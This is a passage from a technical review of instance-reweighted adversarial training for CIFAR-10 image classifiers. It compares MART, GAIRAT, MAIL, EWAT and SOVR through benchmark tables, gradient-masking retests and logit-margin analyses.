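RobustBench lists a MART network with 87.50% natural accuracy and 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network is a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra data, and Wang and colleagues reported 65.04% under PGD-20 for the same design. RobustBench also lists networks from the papers that introduced RST and UAT++, the other two methods in their comparison, so readers can roughly check the original ranking.

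| Method | PGD-20, from the MART paper | AutoAttack, from the leaderboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 65.04 | 56.29 | 8.8 |
| RST | 63.10 | 59.53 | 3.6 |
| UAT++ | 62.76 | 56.03 | 6.7 |

MART goes from 1.9 points ahead of RST to 3.2 points behind, and ends up almost level with UAT++. The MART entry's natural accuracy is 1.2 points higher than in the paper, which suggests that the two columns describe networks from different training runs. For RST, the natural accuracies agree to within 0.01 points.

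MART was ninth in an early copy of the RobustBench list, from about November 2020, and had dropped to 54th by April 2026. The entry one place above it is a PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network, trained with a million synthetic images.

### The leading results up to 2026

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by more than 17 points since MART's entry, and almost none of that gain comes from weighting examples. According to Bunzel, the 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, so results after 2024 have to come from papers.

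*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares many of the leading methods. Most follow a 2023 approach that uses the TRADES loss to train a large network on millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator). The table shows the paper's figures, with the leaderboard's first entry added in the last row. IKL is a modified KL term from 2024, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, a different type of network from the WideResNets.

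| Network | Synthetic images | Loss | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | Adversarial training baseline | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | IKL | 85.31 | 57.15 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | TRADES | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | TRADES | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | IKL | 92.16 | 67.75 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | TRADES | 93.25 | 70.69 |
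| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | TRADES | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | TRADES with alignment term | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | TRADES | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Data made the largest difference. The first million synthetic images came with a gain of eight points, even though the network was slightly smaller. Increasing the number of images to 20 million and training for six times as many epochs added another four points on the same network. Larger networks and still more images brought the remaining gains, but these changes mostly happened together, so their effects are hard to separate.

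Changes to the loss mattered less, and their benefit tended to shrink as the data grew. IKL added 1.9 points without synthetic images but only 0.4 with 20 million. Huang and colleagues' alignment term, which rewards the classifier for forming internal features similar to the diffusion model's, added 2.4 points without synthetic images and 0.7 in the best network. MART's gain over plain adversarial training in the DeepMind study also shrank, from 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 alone to nothing with extra data.

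The leaderboard's first entry comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who used TRADES with λ = 5 for every example. They chose the network size and amount of data by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from these two quantities and the quality of the synthetic images. This let them match the previous record with 20% less computation, then surpass it with more. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with slightly more than 10²¹ for their best network. They conclude that further progress needs better architectures and more efficient training algorithms, which could include new losses. But they fitted the formulas only to networks trained with the same loss, so the formulas cannot predict the effect of a different one.

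Kai Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported a higher figure in June 2026. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that assigns an image to the nearest class centre. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and natural accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer computes some of the class centres from the other images in the same batch, in a way that obstructs gradients, so Wang attacked smoother substitutes for the network and added Square Attack. The result is less certain than an ordinary AutoAttack score. An earlier addition to the same network lost two points when researchers adapted an attack to it.

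None of these leading methods weights examples by how likely the network is to misclassify them. The best-known methods that do weight examples rank much lower on the leaderboard. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* is 35th with 59.64%, measured at the slightly smaller ε of 0.031, and MART is 54th. The geometry-aware network is only 0.1 points ahead of RST, which has the same architecture and also uses extra data but weights all examples equally.

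This ranking is weak evidence against example weights, because the top networks were trained with far more data and computation. A fair test would train one of them twice on the same synthetic images, once with TRADES and once with a weighted loss. The closest available experiment is the DeepMind comparison with 500,000 extra images, in which MART scored 1.2 points lower than TRADES.

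## 2020–2021: weights based on distance to the decision boundary

MART weights only its KL penalty, while two later methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, weight the whole adversarial loss. Both give the most weight to examples that an attack can easily push across the decision boundary or that are already on the wrong side. GAIRAT, introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, measures closeness to the boundary by counting attack steps, while MAIL compares probabilities.

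### The argument from limited capacity

The case for GAIRAT starts from the difficulty of fitting adversarial training images. In ordinary training, networks such as ResNet-18 can fit all the natural CIFAR-10 training images. In the GAIRAT experiments, networks of several sizes hardly reached zero error on the adversarial training images after 100 epochs of plain adversarial training. Adding many more parameters reduced this error only a little, and a larger ε increased it. At ε = 16/255, even the error on natural training images stayed above zero.

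They argue that capacity is scarce because adversarial training has to keep the output stable throughout the ε-ball around each image, and the volume of this ball grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Training should therefore use that capacity for the images that help to place the decision boundary. They call images near the boundary "attackable" and images far from it "guarded". During plain adversarial training, the number of guarded images grows, with a sudden jump when the learning rate first falls. They argue that the guarded images then outweigh the few attackable ones in training and cause robust overfitting.

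The GAIRAT paper argues for giving extra weight to images that the network gets wrong, even though cross-entropy already gives them larger gradients. Its reason is that a network trained on high-loss adversarial examples learns to prevent them, which makes the size of the loss a poorer guide to which images matter. The paper calls this the blocking effect.

Even if capacity is limited, the argument does not show which images it should be used to fit. A network that cannot fit every image might also do better if training ignored the ones it is least able to fit.

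### GAIRAT: counting attack steps

GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary during the attack that adversarial training runs anyway:

1. Start at the natural image x with a count κ of zero.
2. If the network classifies the current point correctly, add one to κ.
3. Take one PGD step.
4. Repeat the second and third steps K times, usually ten, and use the final point as x̂.

The count approximates the number of steps needed to fool the network. It is normally zero for a misclassified example and K for an image that withstands the whole attack. The weight is:

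w = (1 + tanh(λ′ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

Because tanh rises from −1 to 1, w lies between 0 and 1. The parameter λ′, unrelated to the trade-off parameter λ, shifts the point where the weight drops. The table gives the weight for K = 10, along with two alternatives that were also tried.

| Weight function | κ = 0 | κ = 3 | κ = 5 | κ = 7 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, λ′ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
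| GAIRAT, λ′ = −1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic, σ(5(1 − 2κ/K)) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Linear, 1 − κ/(K + 1) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

GAIRAT's weight drops sharply from near one to near zero at about five steps. Lowering λ′ makes the drop come earlier, which raised accuracy under PGD-20 but lowered natural accuracy. An infinite λ′ gives every image a weight of one, which is plain adversarial training. Of the three weight functions, the tanh version had the highest PGD-20 accuracy. Since (1 + tanh z)/2 equals σ(2z), it is the logistic version with twice the slope, so a steeper weight did better in these tests. But the developers judged all these choices by PGD-20.

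Training then rescales the weights so that they average one within each batch. If a batch of ten images contains eight that withstand the attack and two that the network misclassifies, the two misclassified images get weights of about 5 each, and the other eight get weights close to zero. Real batches may be similar. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2 under GAIRAT.

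All weights stay at one during a burn-in period, because the step count is not very informative before the network has learned to classify. It lasted 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and 60 of 120 for WideResNet-32-10. In both cases it ended when the learning rate first fell, around when robust overfitting usually begins. A shorter burn-in gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 and slightly lower natural accuracy.

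Of the three worked examples, A has κ = 10 and C has κ = 0. B's κ depends on how quickly the attack succeeds. With λ′ = 0, B contributes 28% of the weighted loss if its κ is 3, but less than 1% if its κ is 7. In both cases, C contributes nearly all the rest and A almost nothing.

### Misclassified examples and outliers

GAIRAT's formal objective requires weights to decrease with distance from the decision boundary only for correctly classified images. It sets no rule for misclassified images. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* says that training could discard those far from the boundary as outliers and give large weights to those just across it. GAIRAT does not treat any images as outliers and gives every misclassified image a large weight.

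The step count κ is zero both for a picture that the network narrowly gets wrong and for a picture of a truck labelled "car", so it cannot distinguish them. Both receive nearly the maximum weight. Wrong labels are a greater risk for GAIRAT than for MART because GAIRAT puts its extra weight on the cross-entropy, which pushes the network towards the wrong label.

### MAIL: a probability margin

MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning) replaces the step count with a continuous measure. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), three of whose authors had also worked on GAIRAT, gives two reasons for the change.

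First, the count depends on the path of the attack. For one CIFAR-10 image, PGD stopped making progress at about the 14th step and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, so the image looked safe. But a version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network at the 15th step.

The other reason is that the count takes only a few values, and its highest value is ambiguous. GAIRAT checks the network's prediction before each step but not after the last one, so an image that is first misclassified after the tenth and final step gets the same count as one that is never misclassified. Wang, Liu and colleagues found vulnerable images among those with the maximum count, which GAIRAT gives almost no weight.

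MAIL uses the probability margin, which is the true-class probability minus the highest probability of any other class:

m = p_y − max over k ≠ y of p_k

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the network gives the wrong answer. It resembles the logit margin but comes after the softmax. The weight is:

w = σ(−a(m − b))

The slope a controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and the offset b is the margin at which the weight is one half. As in GAIRAT, the weights average one within each batch and take effect only after a burn-in period, here 74 epochs.

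The margin can be computed on the natural or the adversarial image. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried both and chose the adversarial image, which did slightly better in most of their tests. They used a slope of 10 and an offset of −0.5 for plain adversarial training, and a slope of 2 and an offset of 0 for the combinations with TRADES and MART. The table shows the worked examples under both settings, before rescaling.

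| | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on x̂ | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.75 |
| Weight, slope 10 and offset −0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.018 | 0.92 |
| Weight, slope 2 and offset 0 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

With the steep setting, the weight reaches one half only when a wrong class leads by 50 percentage points. B, which lies just across the boundary after the attack, gets about a fiftieth of C's weight, even though examples near the boundary were supposed to be the important ones. The gentle setting keeps every weight between 0.12 and 0.88, so every image still contributes to training.

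A further experiment suggests that making the weights continuous mattered little. In the version combined with TRADES, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a step function that allows only two weights, 0.2 and 0.8. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3%, compared with 50.6% for the sigmoid, and repeated runs varied by about 0.2 points. Using the logit margin instead of the probability margin lowered accuracy more, to 49.2%. They had expected this because typical logit margins can differ greatly from class to class.

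The margin also depends on the attack, but only through the point x̂ where the attack ends. A stronger attack would end at a different point, usually one with a lower margin.

MAIL gives the largest weights to images with strongly negative margins, meaning those that the network confidently assigns to a class other than their label. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled images may therefore get excessive weight and lead the network to fit noise. In principle, strongly negative margins could instead be used to identify likely outliers.

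### Combinations with TRADES and MART

The GAIRAT and MAIL weights can also be used in other losses. In the table, w is either weight, q is the highest wrong-class probability on x̂, and KL is the divergence between the outputs on x and x̂. MAIL-AT is MAIL applied to plain adversarial training.

| Method | Loss on one example |
|---|---|
| GAIRAT, MAIL-AT | w · CE(p(x̂), y) |
| GAIR-TRADES | w · CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL |
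| MAIL-TRADES | CE(p(x), y) + λ · w · KL |
| GAIR-MART | −w · log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − q) + λ · KL · (1 − p_y(x)) |
| MAIL-MART | w · [−log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − q)] + λ · KL · (1 − p_y(x)) |

GAIRAT and MAIL weight different terms of the loss when combined with TRADES. The GAIRAT paper argues for weighting the natural-image term, because TRADES generates x̂ without using the label, so the label affects training only through the natural image. MAIL-TRADES weights the KL term instead, which makes it more like MART.

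The combinations with MART keep MART's weight on the KL term and add a second weight to the boosted cross-entropy. GAIR-MART applies the second weight only to the first logarithm, so a safe image such as A still contributes a little to training through its margin term, 0.105, even when w is almost zero. MAIL-MART weights both logarithms but uses the gentle setting.

GAIRAT also works with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops the attack soon after it has fooled the network. The result is GAIR-FAT.

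### The reported gains

The GAIRAT paper reports medians over five runs of each method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. The table shows the best checkpoints, chosen by accuracy under PGD-20. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. The two TRADES rows use a WideResNet-34-10, and the others use a WideResNet-32-10.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
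| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 |
| TRADES | 84.88 | 56.43 | 54.33 |
| GAIR-TRADES | 86.99 | 63.32 | 56.77 |

Compared with plain adversarial training, GAIRAT gained 5.9 points of accuracy under PGD-20 and lost 1.2 points of natural accuracy. GAIR-FAT beat plain adversarial training on all three measures, which the GAIRAT paper took as evidence that greater robustness does not have to reduce natural accuracy. The paper also reports that GAIR-MART was more robust than MART under PGD-20.

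In the same table, moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for TRADES but by 6.6 for GAIR-TRADES, so PGD-20 was missing many adversarial examples for GAIR-TRADES.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used stronger attacks to test GAIRAT, MAIL and their combinations. These are averages over five runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. They did not report CW results for three of the combinations.

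| Method | Natural | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| GAIR-TRADES | 78.52 | 51.67 | – | 44.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |
| MART | 82.28 | 53.50 | 51.59 | 48.40 |
| GAIR-MART | 84.45 | 53.16 | – | 46.00 |
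| MAIL-MART | 84.12 | 53.65 | – | 47.20 |

GAIRAT beat plain adversarial training by 5.9 points under PGD-100 but trailed it by 11.6 points under AutoAttack. Another set of GAIRAT runs in the same paper averaged 36.3% under AutoAttack, still far behind plain adversarial training. MAIL-AT beat plain adversarial training by 6.3 points under PGD-100 and trailed it only slightly under AutoAttack.

Adding MAIL's or GAIRAT's weights to MART's boosted cross-entropy raised natural accuracy by about two points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, by 1.2 points for MAIL and 2.4 for GAIRAT.

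MAIL-TRADES is the exception. It was 2.5 points more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack, though its natural accuracy was 2.2 points lower. The gain did not carry over reliably to other settings. On a WideResNet-32-10 it shrank to 0.5 points, with natural accuracy 2.4 points lower. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were level, at 24.8% and 24.9%. On SVHN, MAIL-TRADES gained 3.4 points under AutoAttack and lost 4.0 points of natural accuracy. MAIL-TRADES uses the gentle weight setting, so its gains are not evidence for the steep weights of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT.

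### The logit-scaling retest

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., March 2021) was the first detailed challenge to GAIRAT and appeared before MAIL. It attacked a GAIRAT network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, using PGD changed only to multiply all of the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the cross-entropy.

This changes no prediction, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. With a factor of 10, accuracy fell as follows:

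| Attack | Ordinary logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.76 | 43.89 |
| PGD+ | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The figures for ordinary logits match those GAIRAT's developers reported for the end of training. Twenty steps on the rescaled logits lowered accuracy more than 200 ordinary steps, so a longer attack would not have exposed the problem. GAIRAT's accuracy after rescaling was also below the 46.73% its developers measured for plain adversarial training under ordinary PGD-20.

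Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. They argue that GAIRAT biases the network towards certain examples by rescaling their loss, and that this makes the network vulnerable to attacks that scale the logits.

A small example shows how rescaling can redirect an attack. Suppose a network gives an image the logits (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), with the true class first. The cross-entropy gradient lowers the true-class logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, 0.34 and 0.28. Nearly half of the increase goes to the third class, whose logit is further below that of the true class. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the two probabilities to 0.26 and 0.04, so 88% of the increase goes to the second class. The attack then works much like CW, which also did well against GAIRAT. The problem with small logits is the reverse of the masking that Croce and Hein found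 in a network with oversized logits.

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Wang, Liu and colleagues later trained their own GAIRAT networks of the same design and ran AutoAttack on them. They measured 40.3% robust accuracy, against 48.5% for plain adversarial training. Rescaling the logits had therefore probably exposed most but not all of the overestimate.

These results seem to conflict with GAIRAT's published AutoAttack score of about 59.6%. That score belongs to GAIR-RST, a network trained with 500,000 extra images and a different loss:

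CE(p(x), y) + λ · [w · KL(PGD example) + (1 − w) · KL(CW example)]

The two weights in the brackets add up to one, so every image keeps the same total weight on its KL terms. GAIRAT's weight only sets how the penalty is split between a PGD example and a CW example. GAIR-RST therefore doesn't down-weight any image, so its score is not evidence that GAIRAT's usual weighting withstands AutoAttack.

### Responses and competing explanations

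GAIRAT's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply to Hitaj and colleagues. On the code page for *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, they invite others to attack the GAIR-RST network. In the paper's conclusion, they concede that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks, and argue that training against one attack cannot be expected to protect against every other.

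GAIRAT's developers had seen the problem in their own tests, where accuracy under CW fell to around 40% on ResNet-18 for both GAIRAT and plain adversarial training. They blamed the mismatch between CW and the PGD examples used in training. Plain adversarial training also uses only PGD examples, but it scored higher than GAIRAT under CW in later tests, with 51.6% against 39.9% in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments and 49.7% against 45.8% in Gao and colleagues'.

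Gao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on GAIRAT, come closest to a reply. They accept that there is a mismatch but attribute it to the weights. When they ranked the training images by vulnerability, the most vulnerable fifth under PGD differed considerably from that under CW. Weights derived from PGD can therefore give too little weight to images on which CW would fool the model.

Two experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT on CW examples, and its accuracy under CW still fell in the same way. Wang, Liu and colleagues made the same change to MAIL-AT, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.2% to 37.2%.

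Gao and colleagues' remedy, locally reweighted adversarial training, moves weight between the natural and adversarial versions of the same image. When the adversarial loss has a low weight, the natural loss makes up the difference, so no image drops out of training. On ResNet-18, this method's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.60%, well above GAIRAT's 32.57% but almost the same as the 48.57% from plain adversarial training.

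*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of gradient masking in GAIRAT. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with GAIRAT scored 57.1% under white-box PGD-100 but only 52.0% under the black-box Square Attack. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Plain adversarial training showed the normal pattern, scoring 54.5% under PGD-100 and 60.1% under Square Attack. MAIL-AT scored nearly the same under both, at 58.9% and 58.3%.

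Fakorede and colleagues also tried a weight that uses neither a step count nor a margin. They multiplied the adversarial cross-entropy by a decreasing function of p_y(x), the quantity that determines MART's weight. Accuracy on ResNet-18 rose by 2.9 points under PGD-100 but fell by 2.4 under AutoAttack. The problem is therefore not limited to how GAIRAT and MAIL measure distance, and may come from giving safe examples too little weight in the cross-entropy. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, attribute the weakness to small logit margins.

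## 2022–2023: why weighted cross-entropy leaves small margins

GAIRAT and MAIL put more weight on images near the decision boundary, but both were less accurate than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. To find out why, Kanai and colleagues examined the logits of individual training images. They concluded that the weights lower the logit margins of easy images without raising those of difficult ones, and they proposed using a different loss function for difficult images instead of a different weight.

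They first measured the problem on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, training with each method three times. PGD and CW took 100 steps here, and the SPSA attack estimates gradients from randomly altered copies of the image. All figures are percentages.

| Method | PGD | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack | Drop, PGD to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 | 4.5 |
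| MART | 54.0 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 7.1 |
| MMA | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 | 14.4 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 | 15.4 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 | 24.3 |

GAIRAT was 9.5 points ahead of plain adversarial training under PGD but 10.3 points behind under AutoAttack. MART was 1.5 points ahead under PGD and 1.1 points behind under AutoAttack. SPSA lowered the accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL more than PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. MART's accuracy was about the same under both SPSA and PGD.

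### Entropy as an earlier explanation

Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, had already offered an explanation. They observed that weighted methods make the internal features of different classes overlap, which leaves more adversarial examples with uncertain predictions that a targeted attack can easily flip. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the output:

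H(x̂) = −Σ_k p_k(x̂) log p_k(x̂)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Their method, EWAT, uses it as a weight:

(1 + H(x̂) / H_mean) · CE(p(x̂), y)

H_mean is the average entropy in the batch. The added 1 makes every image count at least as much as it would in plain adversarial training, whereas GAIRAT's weights can fall almost to zero.

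Entropy does not depend on the label. If the three worked examples formed a batch, image B would have a weight of 2.43. The safe image A and the misclassified image C would both have a weight of 1.79, because their adversarial outputs contain the same three probabilities in a different order. EWAT therefore gives more weight to uncertain images, which are not always the misclassified ones.

An uncertain prediction usually has a small logit margin, so this explanation overlaps with the one from Kanai and colleagues. They prefer the margin because the network's prediction depends only on which logit is largest.

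### Histograms of logit margins

Kanai and colleagues computed the logit margin for the adversarial version of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and plotted the margins as histograms. They used training images because the loss weights apply to those.

The histogram of margins for plain adversarial training had two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images with margins near zero. The histograms for MART, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL had a single, sharper peak near zero. The peak of easy images had disappeared, although the weights were meant to move the difficult images towards larger margins.

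The table shows the average margins at the end of training. Kanai and colleagues report them with the opposite sign, as losses.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 3.66 | 6.96 | 2.41 | 7.55 |
| MART | 3.46 | 5.65 | 1.76 | 8.08 |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 5.69 | 1.36 | 9.32 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 3.91 |
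| MAIL | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.68 | 1.17 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 2.73 | −2.07 | 4.31 |

The diagnosis fits GAIRAT and MAIL best, because their average margins are far below those of plain adversarial training on every dataset. EWAT's margins are also smaller on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is almost the same as plain adversarial training's, so the average margin alone does not predict robustness.

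The two peaks are not always present either. On SVHN, plain adversarial training produced two peaks at epoch 100, but they had merged by epoch 200. The peaks are also hard to see in MAIL's probability margins, because the softmax pushes the margins of most correctly classified images towards the maximum of one.

### Lipschitz constants and guaranteed robustness

How large a margin has to be depends on how fast the logits can change. The Lipschitz constant L_k of logit k limits this speed:

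|z_k(x) − z_k(x′)| ≤ L_k · ‖x − x′‖∞

Inside the ε-ball, the true-class logit can fall by at most L_y · ε, and any other logit can rise by at most L_max · ε, where L_max is the largest of the constants. No attack in the ball can therefore change a correct answer if the logit margin m(x) on the natural image satisfies:

m(x) > (L_max + L_y) · ε

Kanai and colleagues call an image that fails this test "potentially misclassified". It may still be safe, because the logits may change more slowly than the constants allow.

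For image B, the attack lowers the margin from 1.25 to −0.22. With ε = 8/255, or 0.031, L_max + L_y must be at least 47 for that image. Image A has a margin of 3.46, so the guarantee covers it if its L_max + L_y is below 110.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) traces this use of the logit margin to Tsuzuku and colleagues, who used it in a training method in 2018. Kanai and colleagues note that such methods, which aim for guaranteed robustness, produce models that are less robust in attack tests than those produced by adversarial training.

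The inequality also shows that larger margins in the histograms do not always mean greater robustness. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constants by ten, so no image becomes more robust. Margins from two networks are comparable only if their logits change at similar rates as the input changes.

Kanai and colleagues therefore also estimated the share of potentially misclassified images. Exact Lipschitz constants take too much computation, so they used the size of each logit's gradient at the image, which can only underestimate the constant. Most of the weighted methods had a larger share of such images than plain adversarial training, which supports the diagnosis independently of the logits' scale.

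The gradients also help explain why GAIRAT and MAIL did well under PGD. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, and these two methods had the smallest such gradients. MMA had the largest, so its weakness seems to have a different cause.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested whether images with larger logit margins lie further from the decision boundary. For 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks, they estimated the distances with the FAB attack, then ranked the images by margin and by distance. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the networks, including 0.75 for plain adversarial training and 0.68 for MART on ResNet-18. It was only 0.28 for MMA, so MMA's logit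 margins predict its distances poorly. Each correlation compares images within one network, so these results do not show that networks with larger margins are more robust.

### The one-versus-the-rest loss

As a replacement for weighted cross-entropy on difficult images, Kanai and colleagues chose the one-versus-the-rest loss (OVR):

OVR(z, y) = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} log(1 + exp(z_k))

The loss treats classification as a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The first term is small when the true-class logit is well above zero, and each other term is small when the logit for its wrong class is well below zero.

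Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, while OVR depends on their actual values. If the first class is correct, the logits (1.946, 0.693, 0) have a cross-entropy of 0.36 and an OVR loss of 1.93. Subtracting 0.88 from all three leaves the softmax probabilities and the cross-entropy unchanged but lowers the OVR loss to 1.25, because the two wrong-class terms shrink by more than the true-class term grows.

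OVR is never smaller than cross-entropy. For random logits with ten classes, Kanai and colleagues found that it was about four times as large.

They considered penalising small logit margins directly, but that loss involves only the true class and the wrong class with the highest logit, and another class's logit may rise faster under attack. Unlike OVR and cross-entropy, it also isn't guaranteed to produce the classifier with the fewest errors when minimised with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

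### How margins grow under each loss

To compare the losses, Kanai and colleagues analysed a simplified problem with one example and K classes. All logits start at zero, and training changes them directly rather than through a network. They follow a gradient flow, moving continuously in the direction that lowers the loss. Time is denoted by t, and the loss has a constant positive weight w.

Under OVR, each logit moves independently. The true-class logit satisfies z_y + exp(z_y) = wt + 1, and every wrong-class logit equals −z_y, so the margin is 2z_y. Under cross-entropy, the margin m satisfies exp(m) + (K − 1)m = Kwt + 1. For large t:

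- OVR: m ≈ 2 log(wt)
- Cross-entropy: m ≈ log(Kwt)

The ratio of the two margins therefore tends to 2 whatever the weights and the number of classes. A weight only changes the speed of training, since w and t always appear as a product. Solving the equations for ten classes gives these margins:

| Loss and weight | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, w = 0.01 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
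| Cross-entropy, w = 1 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Cross-entropy, w = 5 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 17.7 |
| OVR, w = 0.4 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 25.8 |
| OVR, w = 1 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

Weighting cross-entropy may work so badly because it shrinks the margins of easy images much more than it widens those of difficult ones. In the table, a weight of 5 adds at most 1.7 to the margin, while a weight of 0.01 reduces it by 4.6 to 5.9. GAIRAT gives weights of roughly these sizes to difficult and easy images, respectively. In practice, the weights also change with the margins. When an easy image's margin has shrunk so far that the attack succeeds, its weight rises again, which could explain why the margins gather near zero.

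The ratio of the margins approaches its limit of 2 slowly. With equal weights, the ratio in the table is 1.3 at t = 100 and only 1.7 at t = 1,000,000. With 100 classes, cross-entropy has the larger margin at first.

The assumption that logits move freely is strong. In a real network, all images share the same parameters, so a step that raises one image's margin can lower another's, and the attack finds a new x̂ after every change. Kanai and colleagues checked the result by training networks with each loss on every image. The final average margin under OVR was 1.87 times that under cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, 1.78 times with the larger one, 1.76 times on SVHN and 1.56 times on CIFAR-100.

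Research on ordinary training has also found that weights can have little lasting effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influence deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains this theoretically by showing that, on separable data, training converges to the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights, and the weights change only how fast it converges. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found an early effect on CIFAR-10 images.

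These results apply only partly to adversarial training, because they assume separable data and networks often fail to fit all the adversarial training images. Byrd and Lipton also found that batch normalisation and a penalty on large parameters restore some of the loss weights' influence. The very small margins of GAIRAT and MAIL at the end of training show that their loss weights still had a large effect.

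### SOVR: switching the loss on difficult images

SOVR (switching one-versus-the-rest) uses cross-entropy for easy images and OVR for difficult ones. A training step works as follows:

1. Generate x̂ for every image in the batch with the usual PGD attack on the cross-entropy.
2. Compute the logit margin on each x̂.
3. Put the M% of images with the smallest margins in the difficult group.
4. Add up the cross-entropy of the easy images and c times the OVR loss of the difficult ones, divide by the batch size, and update the network.

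The switch needs no extra attack, so it adds almost no computation. The multiplier c, which Kanai and colleagues write as λ, is unrelated to the trade-off parameter of the KL term. They used M = 40 and c = 0.4 for the smaller CIFAR-10 network, M = 30 and c = 0.4 for the larger one, M = 50 and c = 0.6 for CIFAR-100, and M = 20 and c = 0.2 for SVHN.

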